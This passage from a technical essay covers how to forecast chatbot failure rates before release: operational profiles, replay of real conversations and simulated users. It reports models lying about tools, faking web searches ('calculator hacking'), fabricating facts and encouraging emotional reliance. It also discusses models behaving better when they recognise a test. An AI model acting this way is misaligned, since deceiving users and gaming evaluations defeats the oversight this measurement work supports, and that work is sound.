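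| More than 100 | 0.2% | 200 | 40 | 8.0% |
| All | 100% | 5.0 | 500 | 100% |

The longest 0.2% of conversations contain 8% of all turns, so the test suite depends heavily on whether the tester samples conversations or turns. A *conversation-weighted* suite gives every conversation the same chance of selection. Out of 1,000 conversations, 600 would have one or two turns and only two would have more than 100. A *turn-weighted* suite gives every turn the same chance, with the earlier part of the conversation supplied as context. Out of 1,000 turns, 168 would come from the shortest conversations and 80 from the longest. But half of the turns in the longest conversations are among the first 100, so only about 40 of the 1,000 would test the model after turn 100.

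Conversation weighting is right for estimating how many conversations will contain at least one failure. A developer who wants to know how often a chat ends up encouraging self-harm needs this figure, because a chat counts once even if this happens five times. Turn weighting is right for estimating what share of replies will be wrong, for example when a programmer loses ten minutes to each bad reply. It's also right when the developer plans to compare the forecast with a monitoring system that samples single replies after release.

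The two rates can differ widely. Suppose that the model fails on 1 in 10,000 turns in conversations of up to 100 turns, and on 50 in 10,000 turns in longer ones. The turn-weighted failure rate is

0.92 × 0.01% + 0.08 × 0.5% ≈ 0.049%

Suppose also that every conversation in the top stratum lasts exactly 200 turns. About 63% of them would contain at least one failure, since 1 − 0.995^200 = 0.63. The conversation-weighted rate is then about 0.17%, and the top stratum accounts for nearly three-quarters of it. Multiplying the turn-weighted rate by the average of five turns gives 0.25%, which is too high because some long conversations contain several failures.

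Neither rate gives the share of *people* who will encounter a failure. Someone who has 50 short chats a week counts 50 times in one suite and perhaps 100 times in the other. To forecast harm per user, a developer needs records that show which conversations belong to the same person.

### Adding persistence and hostile intent

The five length strata would be easy to manage on their own. But suppose the tester also divides conversations by persistence (no further attempts after a refusal, one or two, or three or more) and by intent (harmless, unclear or hostile). That makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 cells. Adding six subjects and three system modes brings the total to 810 cells, which would require 81,000 conversations at 100 per cell.

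Many cells would also contain almost no real examples. Long hostile conversations are already scarce in a sample of a million, and splitting them by persistence could leave only a few in a cell.

Evaluators can safely merge two cells if the model fails about equally often in both, because the forecast then stays accurate even if the mix of conversations changes. If the failure rates differ, the merged rate holds only for the old mix. Suppose 2% of the conversations in a merged cell are hostile and half of those fail, while 1% of the others fail. The merged rate is 1.98%. If the hostile share doubles after release, the rate rises to 2.96%, although the model hasn't changed.

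For most chatbots, these merges would be a reasonable start:

- In conversations of one or two turns, ignore persistence, since there's room for at most one further attempt.
- In longer conversations, combine "none" with "one or two" further attempts, and keep "three or more" separate.
- Group subjects by expected risk. Given the results of *The Assistant Axis*, two groups may be enough, with therapy-like and philosophical conversations in one and coding and writing in the other.
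- Keep text, voice and agents as separate profiles, because a turn means something different in each.

This leaves 3 cells for the shortest conversations and 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 for the rest. With two subject groups, the text profile has 54 cells. "Unclear" intent stays separate because merging it with "harmless" would hide some hostile users, and merging it with "hostile" would inflate their number.

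The tester needs failure rates to choose the cells, but can't measure those rates without having cells already. The tester can use results from the previous model to choose the first set. If the new model fails much more often in one part of a merged cell than in another, the tester should split that cell.

A Markov chain can reduce the number of cells further. Poore and Trammell allow several sets of probabilities for the same states, one for each class of user. Hostile users could have their own set, with a higher chance of pushing back again. The chain would then generate both their persistence and the length of their conversations, so the tester wouldn't have to estimate a separate share for every combination. But any dependence missing from the chain will also be missing from the tests.

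### Test what is common, or where faults are likely?

A suite that follows the profile spends most of its conversations on ordinary requests that the model probably handles well. Software testers have argued for decades about whether to test this way. Teams using the Cleanroom development method generally tested by expected use instead of hunting for faults, and the testing specialist Beizer objected that this would lead to false confidence. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) found the case studies on both sides inconclusive, so they compared mathematically which approach would leave users with fewer failures after developers had fixed whatever the tests revealed.

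They call testing by real frequency *operational testing* and the search for faults *debug testing*. In their model, each fault is a set of inputs that fail and that a single fix removes. Fault *i* causes a failure with probability *q*ᵢ per use and with probability *d*ᵢ per debug test. After *T* operational tests, the expected failure rate for users is

Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*T*

and after *T* debug tests drawn from the tester's own choice of inputs it is

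Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)^*T*

If there is only one fault, debug testing is better whenever *d* is larger than *q*. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, the comparison has to use each probability multiplied by the number of tests of that kind the budget allows (an approximation that works when both probabilities are small).

Long conversations can merit extra testing, even though they use many turns. If a fault appears in 5% of conversations of more than 100 turns in the five-stratum profile, and nowhere else, it affects only 1 in 10,000 conversations overall. A suite of 500 conversations chosen by frequency uses about 2,500 turns and has a 5% chance of revealing the fault. The same number of turns is enough for 12 conversations of 200 turns, which have a 46% chance.

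But the tester has to guess correctly where the fault is. If the fault instead appears in 1% of conversations of 3 to 10 turns, it affects 30 times as many conversations. The 500 ordinary conversations then have a 78% chance of revealing it, and the 12 long ones may well reveal nothing.

When a system has many faults, finding more of them doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that users almost never meet, while a common one remains. They also show that which method is better can change as testing continues. In one example, a program has one fault that affects 1 in 1,000 uses and 19 that each affect 1 in 10,000, and debug testing is good at finding only the most common fault. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves a failure rate of 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for operational testing.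 Operational testing catches up at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 it leaves 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for debug testing.

These results don't transfer directly to language models. Frankl and colleagues assume that a fix removes a fault completely and creates no new failures, but retraining a model to behave better in one kind of conversation can change its behaviour in others. They also assume that testers notice every failure and that the same input always gives the same result. Their treatment of interactive programs fits chatbots better, because they count a whole sequence of inputs from a fresh start as one test.

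Zhao's distinction still applies to a release decision, and only operational testing directly estimates how often users will meet a failure. Frankl and colleagues note that debug testing may be the only practical way to find extremely rare failures, but it can't show that none remain. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo also treat the two as complementary in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (2013).

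### Severity

Frankl and colleagues count every failure equally, though they note that some failures can have much worse consequences than others. An alternative is to multiply each failure's frequency by a score for the harm it does, and to allocate tests by the result.

Suppose a chatbot needlessly refuses harmless requests in 2% of the shortest conversations and encourages self-harm in 1 in 1,000 of the longest. In the five-stratum profile, the needless refusals affect 1.2% of all conversations and the encouragement of self-harm affects 2 in a million, so the refusals are 6,000 times as common. If the tester scores encouraging self-harm as 1,000 times as bad, most of the testing effort still goes to the refusals. If the tester scores it as 100,000 times as bad, almost all the effort goes to self-harm. The choice between these scores would effectively decide the test plan, and few people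 could defend one over the other.

Frankl and colleagues suggest avoiding this by applying the analysis separately to each level of failure severity. A developer could set one limit for needless refusals and a much stricter one for encouraging self-harm, then design a suite for each. People would still disagree about the limits, but a low rate of trivial failures could no longer compensate for a serious one.

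### Attackers choose their inputs

A profile based on past use assumes that future users will behave roughly like past ones, but attackers may not. Suppose a wording that always defeats a model's safeguards appears in one conversation in a million until someone posts it on a popular forum. If it then appears in one conversation in a thousand, its contribution to the failure rate rises from 0.0001% to 0.1%. Even a very large sample of conversations from before the post could not have predicted this increase.

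The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in each stratum, so it can't exceed the highest of them, even if many more users move into the riskiest stratum. Reporting the rate for each stratum therefore gives an upper limit on the overall rate, but only while the rates within the strata stay the same. An attacker raises the rate within a stratum by choosing messages that make the model fail.

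Developers should test against skilled attackers separately. In a worst-case test, the developer gives people or automated attackers a fixed amount of time and a fixed number of attempts, then reports the most harmful output they obtained and how much effort it took. This result shouldn't go into the average, because a team breaking through after 40 hours proves the failure is possible but doesn't show how many users will reach it.

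Removing all hostile users from the profile would be a mistake, though. Developers can count and forecast some hostile behavior, such as asking for forbidden instructions, getting a refusal and trying twice more. Poore and Trammell note that a usage model can represent malicious use as well as normal use. Such a model can estimate how often routine hostile requests will succeed, but it shouldn't be treated as a limit on what a determined attacker could do.

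### Errors in the profile

Every profile contains errors, because records are incomplete and users change. Musa wrote a paper on these errors, *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (1994), and argues in the StickyMinds article that even a profile with errors is far better than none. That may justify building a profile, but a developer also needs to know how wrong the forecast could be.

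Two software studies disagree about how much errors in an operational profile affect reliability predictions. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, examined a system with known faults and found that errors in the profile did not greatly affect the predictions. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* used randomly generated programs and found that errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. Both used reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from the pattern of failures during testing, so neither result applies directly to a forecast that adds up failure rates by stratum.

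In that kind of forecast, an error in a stratum's share changes the result by the size of the error times the difference between that stratum's failure rate and the rate of the stratum that lost or gained the conversations. In the earlier example, 63% of conversations with more than 100 turns contained a failure, and the overall rate was about 0.17%. If those conversations really make up 0.4% of the total instead of 0.2%, with correspondingly fewer of one or two turns, the overall rate rises to about 0.30%. Moving 25 times as many conversations, or 5% of the total, from the shortest stratum to the next one adds only about 0.002 percentage points, roughly one-seventieth as much.

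Developers should spend most of their measurement effort on the shares of strata with high failure rates, even when those shares are tiny. They can also repeat the forecast with plausible high and low values for each share and publish the resulting range. For Markov models, *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (Weyns and Runeson, 2007) describes a quick way to estimate how uncertainty in the usage profile affects predicted reliability.

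If use changes after testing, the developer may not need to rerun every test. *Re-certification of software reliability* recommends recalculating the estimate from the existing failure data and the new profile. For a chatbot, this means keeping the failure rate for each stratum and updating only its share of use. But this requires the old suite to have tested each stratum well enough to give a usable rate. A conversation-weighted suite of 1,000 conversations would contain only two with more than 100 turns.

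## Replaying real conversations with a new model

An operational profile specifies what share of conversations belongs to each class, but testers still need conversations to fill the classes. The most realistic ones available before release are those people have already had with the previous model. In a *deployment simulation*, the developer takes prefixes from these conversations and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

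### The five steps

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, giving every message the same chance, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. The new model writes one reply to each prefix, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
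4. The developer fixes the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and counts the share of replies that the grader labels as failures. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone had a 12-turn conversation with GPT-5.2 about a family quarrel, and the draw picks turn 7. GPT-5.4 receives the first six turns as they happened, including GPT-5.2's replies, and then the user's seventh message. It writes its own seventh reply, which is the only one the grader labels. Turns 8 to 12 go unused.

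This produces a turn-weighted suite, so a 200-turn conversation is a hundred times as likely to supply a prefix as a 2-turn one. With the five-stratum profile, about 4% of the prefixes would end after turn 100. The forecast is a rate per reply, which Williams and colleagues report per 100,000 replies.

For its later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead sampled conversations uniformly and replayed only the last reply of each. With the same profile, only 0.2% of those prefixes would end after turn 100, a twentieth as many. The card still gives its forecasts per 100,000 turns. Those forecasts are accurate only if the last turn of a conversation is about as risky as the others, which is doubtful, since a bad reply may be the reason a user left.

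The 2026 study also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It uses conversations with the "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply, and leaves out:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the programming interface (API)
- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, except in a separate experiment
- conversations with file attachments.

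Some of these exclusions probably affect the mix of conversation lengths. People attach files to long pieces of work, and they may choose a Temporary Chat for a subject they don't want on record. The restriction to Thinking models also matters, because most of the harmful conversations Moore and colleagues collected were with GPT-4o, which is not a Thinking model. A developer who wants to forecast failures in long, personal chats would need to check how many remain after the filtering.

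### Direction of change

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

The easiest forecast to check is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers compared the replay's forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. Across three releases this gave 27 rates, 13 of which changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Across all 27 rates, the replay was right for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

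The gap is less impressive given that three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The replay got all three right, but on very little evidence. It forecast between 0.7 and 1.9 extremist replies per 100,000, so with roughly 200,000 prefixes, each correct call seems to have depended on a difference of one flagged reply. Without extremism, the replay would score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10.

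### Predicted rates

The replay also predicts how common a behaviour will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

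| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

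The replay's best prediction was for lying about tools (first row), which became three times as common. The replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst prediction was for *calculator hacking* (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

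A fair test of the replay forecasts is whether they beat the assumption that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. They showed no overall advantage. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the measure chosen in advance was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, both methods also have a median error of about 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model.

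Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where it mattered, beating the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. It won only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. The comparison shows that the replay can detect large changes, which last year's rates cannot. The replay also produces false alarms and errors for behaviours that hardly change, so a developer should look at both its estimate and last year's rate, and investigate when they differ.

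The timing of the forecasts affects how much weight they deserve. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the replay software and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the comparison figures, and correcting them made the replay look worse. The p-value for the replay's advantage over the difficult prompts was 0.13 for the March predictions, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They say the last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

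In hindsight, the audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is the audit's only success so far, but the researchers knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period that it could have found or missed. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, whereas OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

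### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the real product, or because the old prefixes differ from the conversations that people will have with the new model. The researchers separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Nothing changes in that replay except the environment, so any difference from the real rate must come from the software, apart from chance. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

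forecast / real rate = (same-model replay / real rate) × (forecast / same-model replay)

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of 100,000 real replies. The same-model replay gives 10, and the forecast from the old prefixes gives 15. The environment has halved the rate, and the old prefixes have then raised it by half. Because the two errors partly cancel, someone who saw only the forecast would think the replay more faithful than it is.

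Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The old prefixes therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between how they generated replies and how ChatGPT does, which they have since fixed. The GPT-5.6 card reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content, which suggests the fix helped, although it doesn't cover calculator hacking or the other deceptive behaviours.

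In that card, OpenAI also reduced the remaining problem by comparing the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol with a same-model replay of GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.5's real rate. If the software distorts both replays equally, the distortion cancels out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, with no other change large enough to distinguish from chance. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the pipeline too much. To learn from step 5, a developer has to keep the old version of the pipeline running.

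The age of the prefixes also matters. For many behaviours, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during the deployment. The researchers sampled prefixes from long periods, and they now think the most recent weeks might have been better.

### Whether models recognise a replay

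Realistic prefixes can also make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or an evaluation, and they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

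| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.03% |

On the first measure, the replay is practically the same as real use. The real conversations that the model mistook for evaluations were mostly from people testing its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It recognised the traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

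The other two measures were somewhat lower in the replay than in real use. One explanation, from a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and the replay without simulated tools may produce fewer such events.

However, this evidence comes from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast, the new model's predecessor would have written the earlier replies. The new model might detect an abrupt change in the assistant's style at the last message, and it would have more earlier text to compare after 100 turns than after two. Testers can check this by running the same classifier on cross-model replays and sorting the results by prefix length.

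### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's records, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random conversations from *WildChat* and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply of each. The mean error relative to the rates in real use was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Replaying the public conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

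That is better than one might expect from chats recorded two or three years earlier with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looks more closely at where the public data fall short, adding o3 and GPT-5 to the comparison. For six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with tools and longer tasks, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. An outsider can therefore learn something about harassment or hate from *WildChat*, but should not rely on it for anything resembling agentic work.

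Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model was being deceptive. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error for these behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty.

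In this form, the public version is close to useless for long conversations. About 67% of the sampled chats had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. *WildChat* reports that 3.7% of conversations have more than ten turns, so about 3,700 of the 100,000 replies would come after turn ten. If a behaviour occurs in 30 of 100,000 replies, we would expect to see it about once in those 3,700. Even if it became three times as common after turn ten, we would expect only about three cases, too few to distinguish the increase from chance.

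Sheahan and Carroll also used the public chats to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each of 10,000 replies per model contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, the two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri is Anthropic's tool for generating multi-turn test conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. Short chats may still not be enough to compare models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. Two models can also keep the same order at every length while the gap between them grows much larger, which a ranking would not show.

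### Coding agents

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool results for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. At first, a judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the judge's error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original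 conversation helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which becomes more likely as the turn goes on.

OpenAI already uses such simulations for release decisions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. For agents, a replay can produce a long output, because one turn can contain hours of work. OpenAI has reason to want long replays, because during limited internal use of a long-running model it saw failures that its existing tests had missed.

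### What replay can and cannot show about long conversations

When a chat conversation is replayed up to turn 150, the first 149 replies come from the old model and the new model writes only the last. The test can show how the new model behaves after a long history written by its predecessor, including any trouble caused by the amount of text, by instructions given much earlier, or by what the user has said. It does not measure drift that the new model's own earlier replies would cause.

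This omission could bias the forecast in either direction. If the new model flatters users a little more at each turn, the replay would make it look better than it is, because every conversation would start from the old model's fairly sober replies. If the old model was the one that flattered users, the new model might continue in the tone of the earlier replies and look worse than it is. Li and colleagues' experiments with replaced replies, described earlier, suggest that the content of earlier replies affects later ones.

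The user messages in the prefix have the same problem, because how often people try again depends partly on how often the model refuses. The replay therefore tests the new model against how persistently users responded to the old one. It also can't predict longer conversations when the new model is more engaging.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single reply does not capture how the user and the model adapt to each other. They say that in preliminary experiments they "did not find meaningful improvements" to their estimates from simulating several turns, but they give no figures. Simulating more turns may well make little difference to the rates they were estimating, because those are averages over all replies and most replies come early in a conversation, but this is weak evidence about how a model behaves at turn 150.

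A calculation with the five-stratum profile shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that a new model fails on 10 of every 100,000 replies up to turn 100. After that, its own earlier replies would raise the rate to 100 in 100,000, but with the old model's replies in the context it stays at 10. The replay forecasts 10 in 100,000 overall. The real rate is

0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 13.6 in 100,000

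so the forecast is off by a factor of 1.36, less than the study's median error. Nobody checking it after release would suspect anything. Yet about 10% of 200-turn conversations would contain a failure, when the replay had implied 2%.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, so that the earlier replies were the model's own, no rate changed by more than about 2.5-fold. The source of the earlier replies therefore does not seem to have a very large effect on average, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two sets of conversations also came from different months and different users, and in the five-stratum profile one prefix in five is an opening message with no earlier reply.

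The study doesn't break down its results by conversation length, even in the appendices. The rate for encouraging emotional reliance, one of the behaviours most likely to build up over a long chat, was three times the forecast. Long conversations or the environment might explain the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which. OpenAI could check by sorting the replies it already has by turn number and comparing the two sets of prefixes at each turn number. If the gap between them widened after turn 50 or 100, the new model's own replies would be a likely cause. The sample might be too small for rare behaviours, but Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky prefixes and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

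Even a perfect breakdown would give failure rates per reply, not per conversation. In the earlier example, 0.5% of replies failed and about 63% of 200-turn conversations contained at least one failure, but that assumed failures were independent. If the failures are concentrated in a few conversations where half of all replies are bad, only 1% of conversations contain any. With one graded reply from each conversation, the two cases look identical. To distinguish them, a tester has to let the new model write many replies in the same conversation, which requires new user messages that respond to those replies, because the recorded ones respond to the old model.

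## Simulating users through whole conversations

To see where thousands of conversations with a new model would lead, a tester usually needs a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. The user messages in a log were written in reply to an older model, so they may not fit what the new model says. Suppose a user in a logged conversation says they are leaving their job to sell an engine that runs without fuel. The old model objected, so the user's next message defends the engine. If the new model praises the engine, a real user would be more likely to ask about investors, and the model would answer with its own praise already in the context.

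### Goal and manner

The tester gives the simulated user a goal and a writing style. Without a specified style, language models playing users tend to write like assistants, in long, polite, complete sentences. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used *WildChat* conversations to build 7,275 profiles of real users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as to ask for more options when unsatisfied, with examples from the person's messages. GPT-4o then judged whether simulated and real conversations matched on five traits.

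Profiles raised the average match from 24.2% to 45.3%. But technical knowledge, one of the five traits, matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four, profiles raised the average from about 7% to 33%, so a simulator with a profile still usually failed to match the person it was imitating.

Handwritten instructions can make simulated users less realistic. Zhu and colleagues found that models told to play an angry customer exaggerated the part, sometimes adding stage directions such as "sniffling". A tester who wants persistent users should probably describe what such people do, such as asking again in fewer words after a refusal, instead of telling the model to be stubborn.

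Simulated users can also be too helpful. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a real user complained that a program's colours were "just like not updating". A simulated user with the same goal told the agent which function calls to fix and in which file. When GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the user, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. A test with such simulated users will overrate an agent that can't find its own mistakes.

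### Leaving, tool results and the stopping limit

After each reply, the simulator has to decide whether the user continues. The simplest rule is to let the language model end the conversation when the simulated user is satisfied. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators on tasks from about 1,000 real conversations. They made every simulated user continue to turn 4 and stopped every conversation after turn 10.

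One of the seven, GPT-5.2 with a persona written for each task, averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, the same as real users. But its conversations tended to be longer on subjects where real users' conversations were shorter (a correlation of −0.28 across 16 subjects), and it wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. A matching average is weak evidence that simulated users leave when real ones would. A model trained on real user messages did better on most measures, but it also had trouble ending conversations at the right point.

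If the tested model uses tools, the tester also has to supply the tools' results. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screen Before You Serve* for customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. When an agent called a tool, for example to look up a card delivery, the simulator invented a result in the right format and kept it consistent with earlier ones. A card looked up twice should have the same status unless something happened in between. This tests how the agent uses its tools, but it won't reveal a slow or faulty database.

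The last part is a limit on turns, which keeps a conversation that never ends from running up costs. The limit should be well above the conversation lengths the test is meant to cover, or it will end long conversations before the leaving rule does.

### Drawing a target length

A tester could draw a length of 60 turns from the operational profile and order the simulated user to keep talking until then. If the user has got what it wanted by turn 15, the rest will be padding. It is better to treat the drawn length as the time the user has available:

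1. Draw a stratum from the profile, then a length from the real conversations in that stratum.
2. Take the goal from a real conversation of about that length, including the tasks the person brought up later.
3. Let the user leave early after succeeding or giving up. If the conversation is still going at the target length, have the user finish and leave.
4. Try this with the old model first, compare the lengths with its real conversations, and adjust the goals and the leaving rule. Then keep the settings fixed for the new model.

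Step 3 can only shorten conversations, so the simulated lengths will fall below the profile unless the tester compensates. If 40% of the conversations meant for the 31–100 stratum end before turn 31, the tester has to start 167 to get 100 that reach that turn. The results should also include the other 67, because a user may have left because of a bad reply. The tester can report failures by both intended and actual length. If conversations run longer with the new model than with the old one, that may be a real effect of the model, and the tester shouldn't adjust the results to remove it.

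Changing how simulated users write can also change how long their conversations last. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people who were getting help with maths or writing a document. The real conversations averaged 7.8 turns in maths and 6.9 in writing. Instructing simulated users to write shorter messages brought their message length closer to that of real users, but their average conversation grew from 7.3 to 9.7 turns in maths and from 8.8 to 11.9 in writing. Users who say less in each message may need more messages. Simulated users with detailed profiles averaged 8.2 turns in maths and 7.1 in writing, close to the real averages.

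### The Nubank study

Alcobaça and colleagues had an unusually good basis for comparison because Nubank had already released four versions of its Card Delivery agent. For each version, they compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. The simulator, Snowglobe, was a product of Guardrails AI, and two of the company's staff co-wrote the study. Simulated customers left after reaching their goal or finding that they couldn't, and no conversation went past eight turns.

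| Measure | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Median turns | 3 | 6 |
| One or two turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Six turns or more | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| Eight turns or more | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| Median words from the user in the whole conversation | 19 | 111 |
| At least 200 words from the user | 0.1% | 14.9% |

The simulation produced too few single-turn conversations and none as long as the longest real ones. In 24.3% of real conversations, the customer asked one question and left. The real 95th percentile was ten turns, but simulated conversations were stopped at eight. A quarter of them reached that limit, so it is unknown how much longer those customers would have stayed. The simulated customers also wrote about six times as many words in total, in roughly twice as many turns, so their messages were about three times as long.

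GPT-4.1 Mini then checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a replacement card. The next table gives the average failure rate across the five checks. It also includes results from a simpler simulator without Snowglobe's scenario planning, in which one language model played the customer and another invented the tool results.

| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
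|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, and its scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the real ones, so the usefulness of the results can depend on how a tester builds the simulator.

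Four versions are very few, though. A random guess at the order would get at most one neighbouring pair wrong one time in six, and two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time. The simulation also got the sizes of the changes wrong. Between versions 1 and 2, the real failure rate rose by 2.9 points and the simulated one by 22.5.

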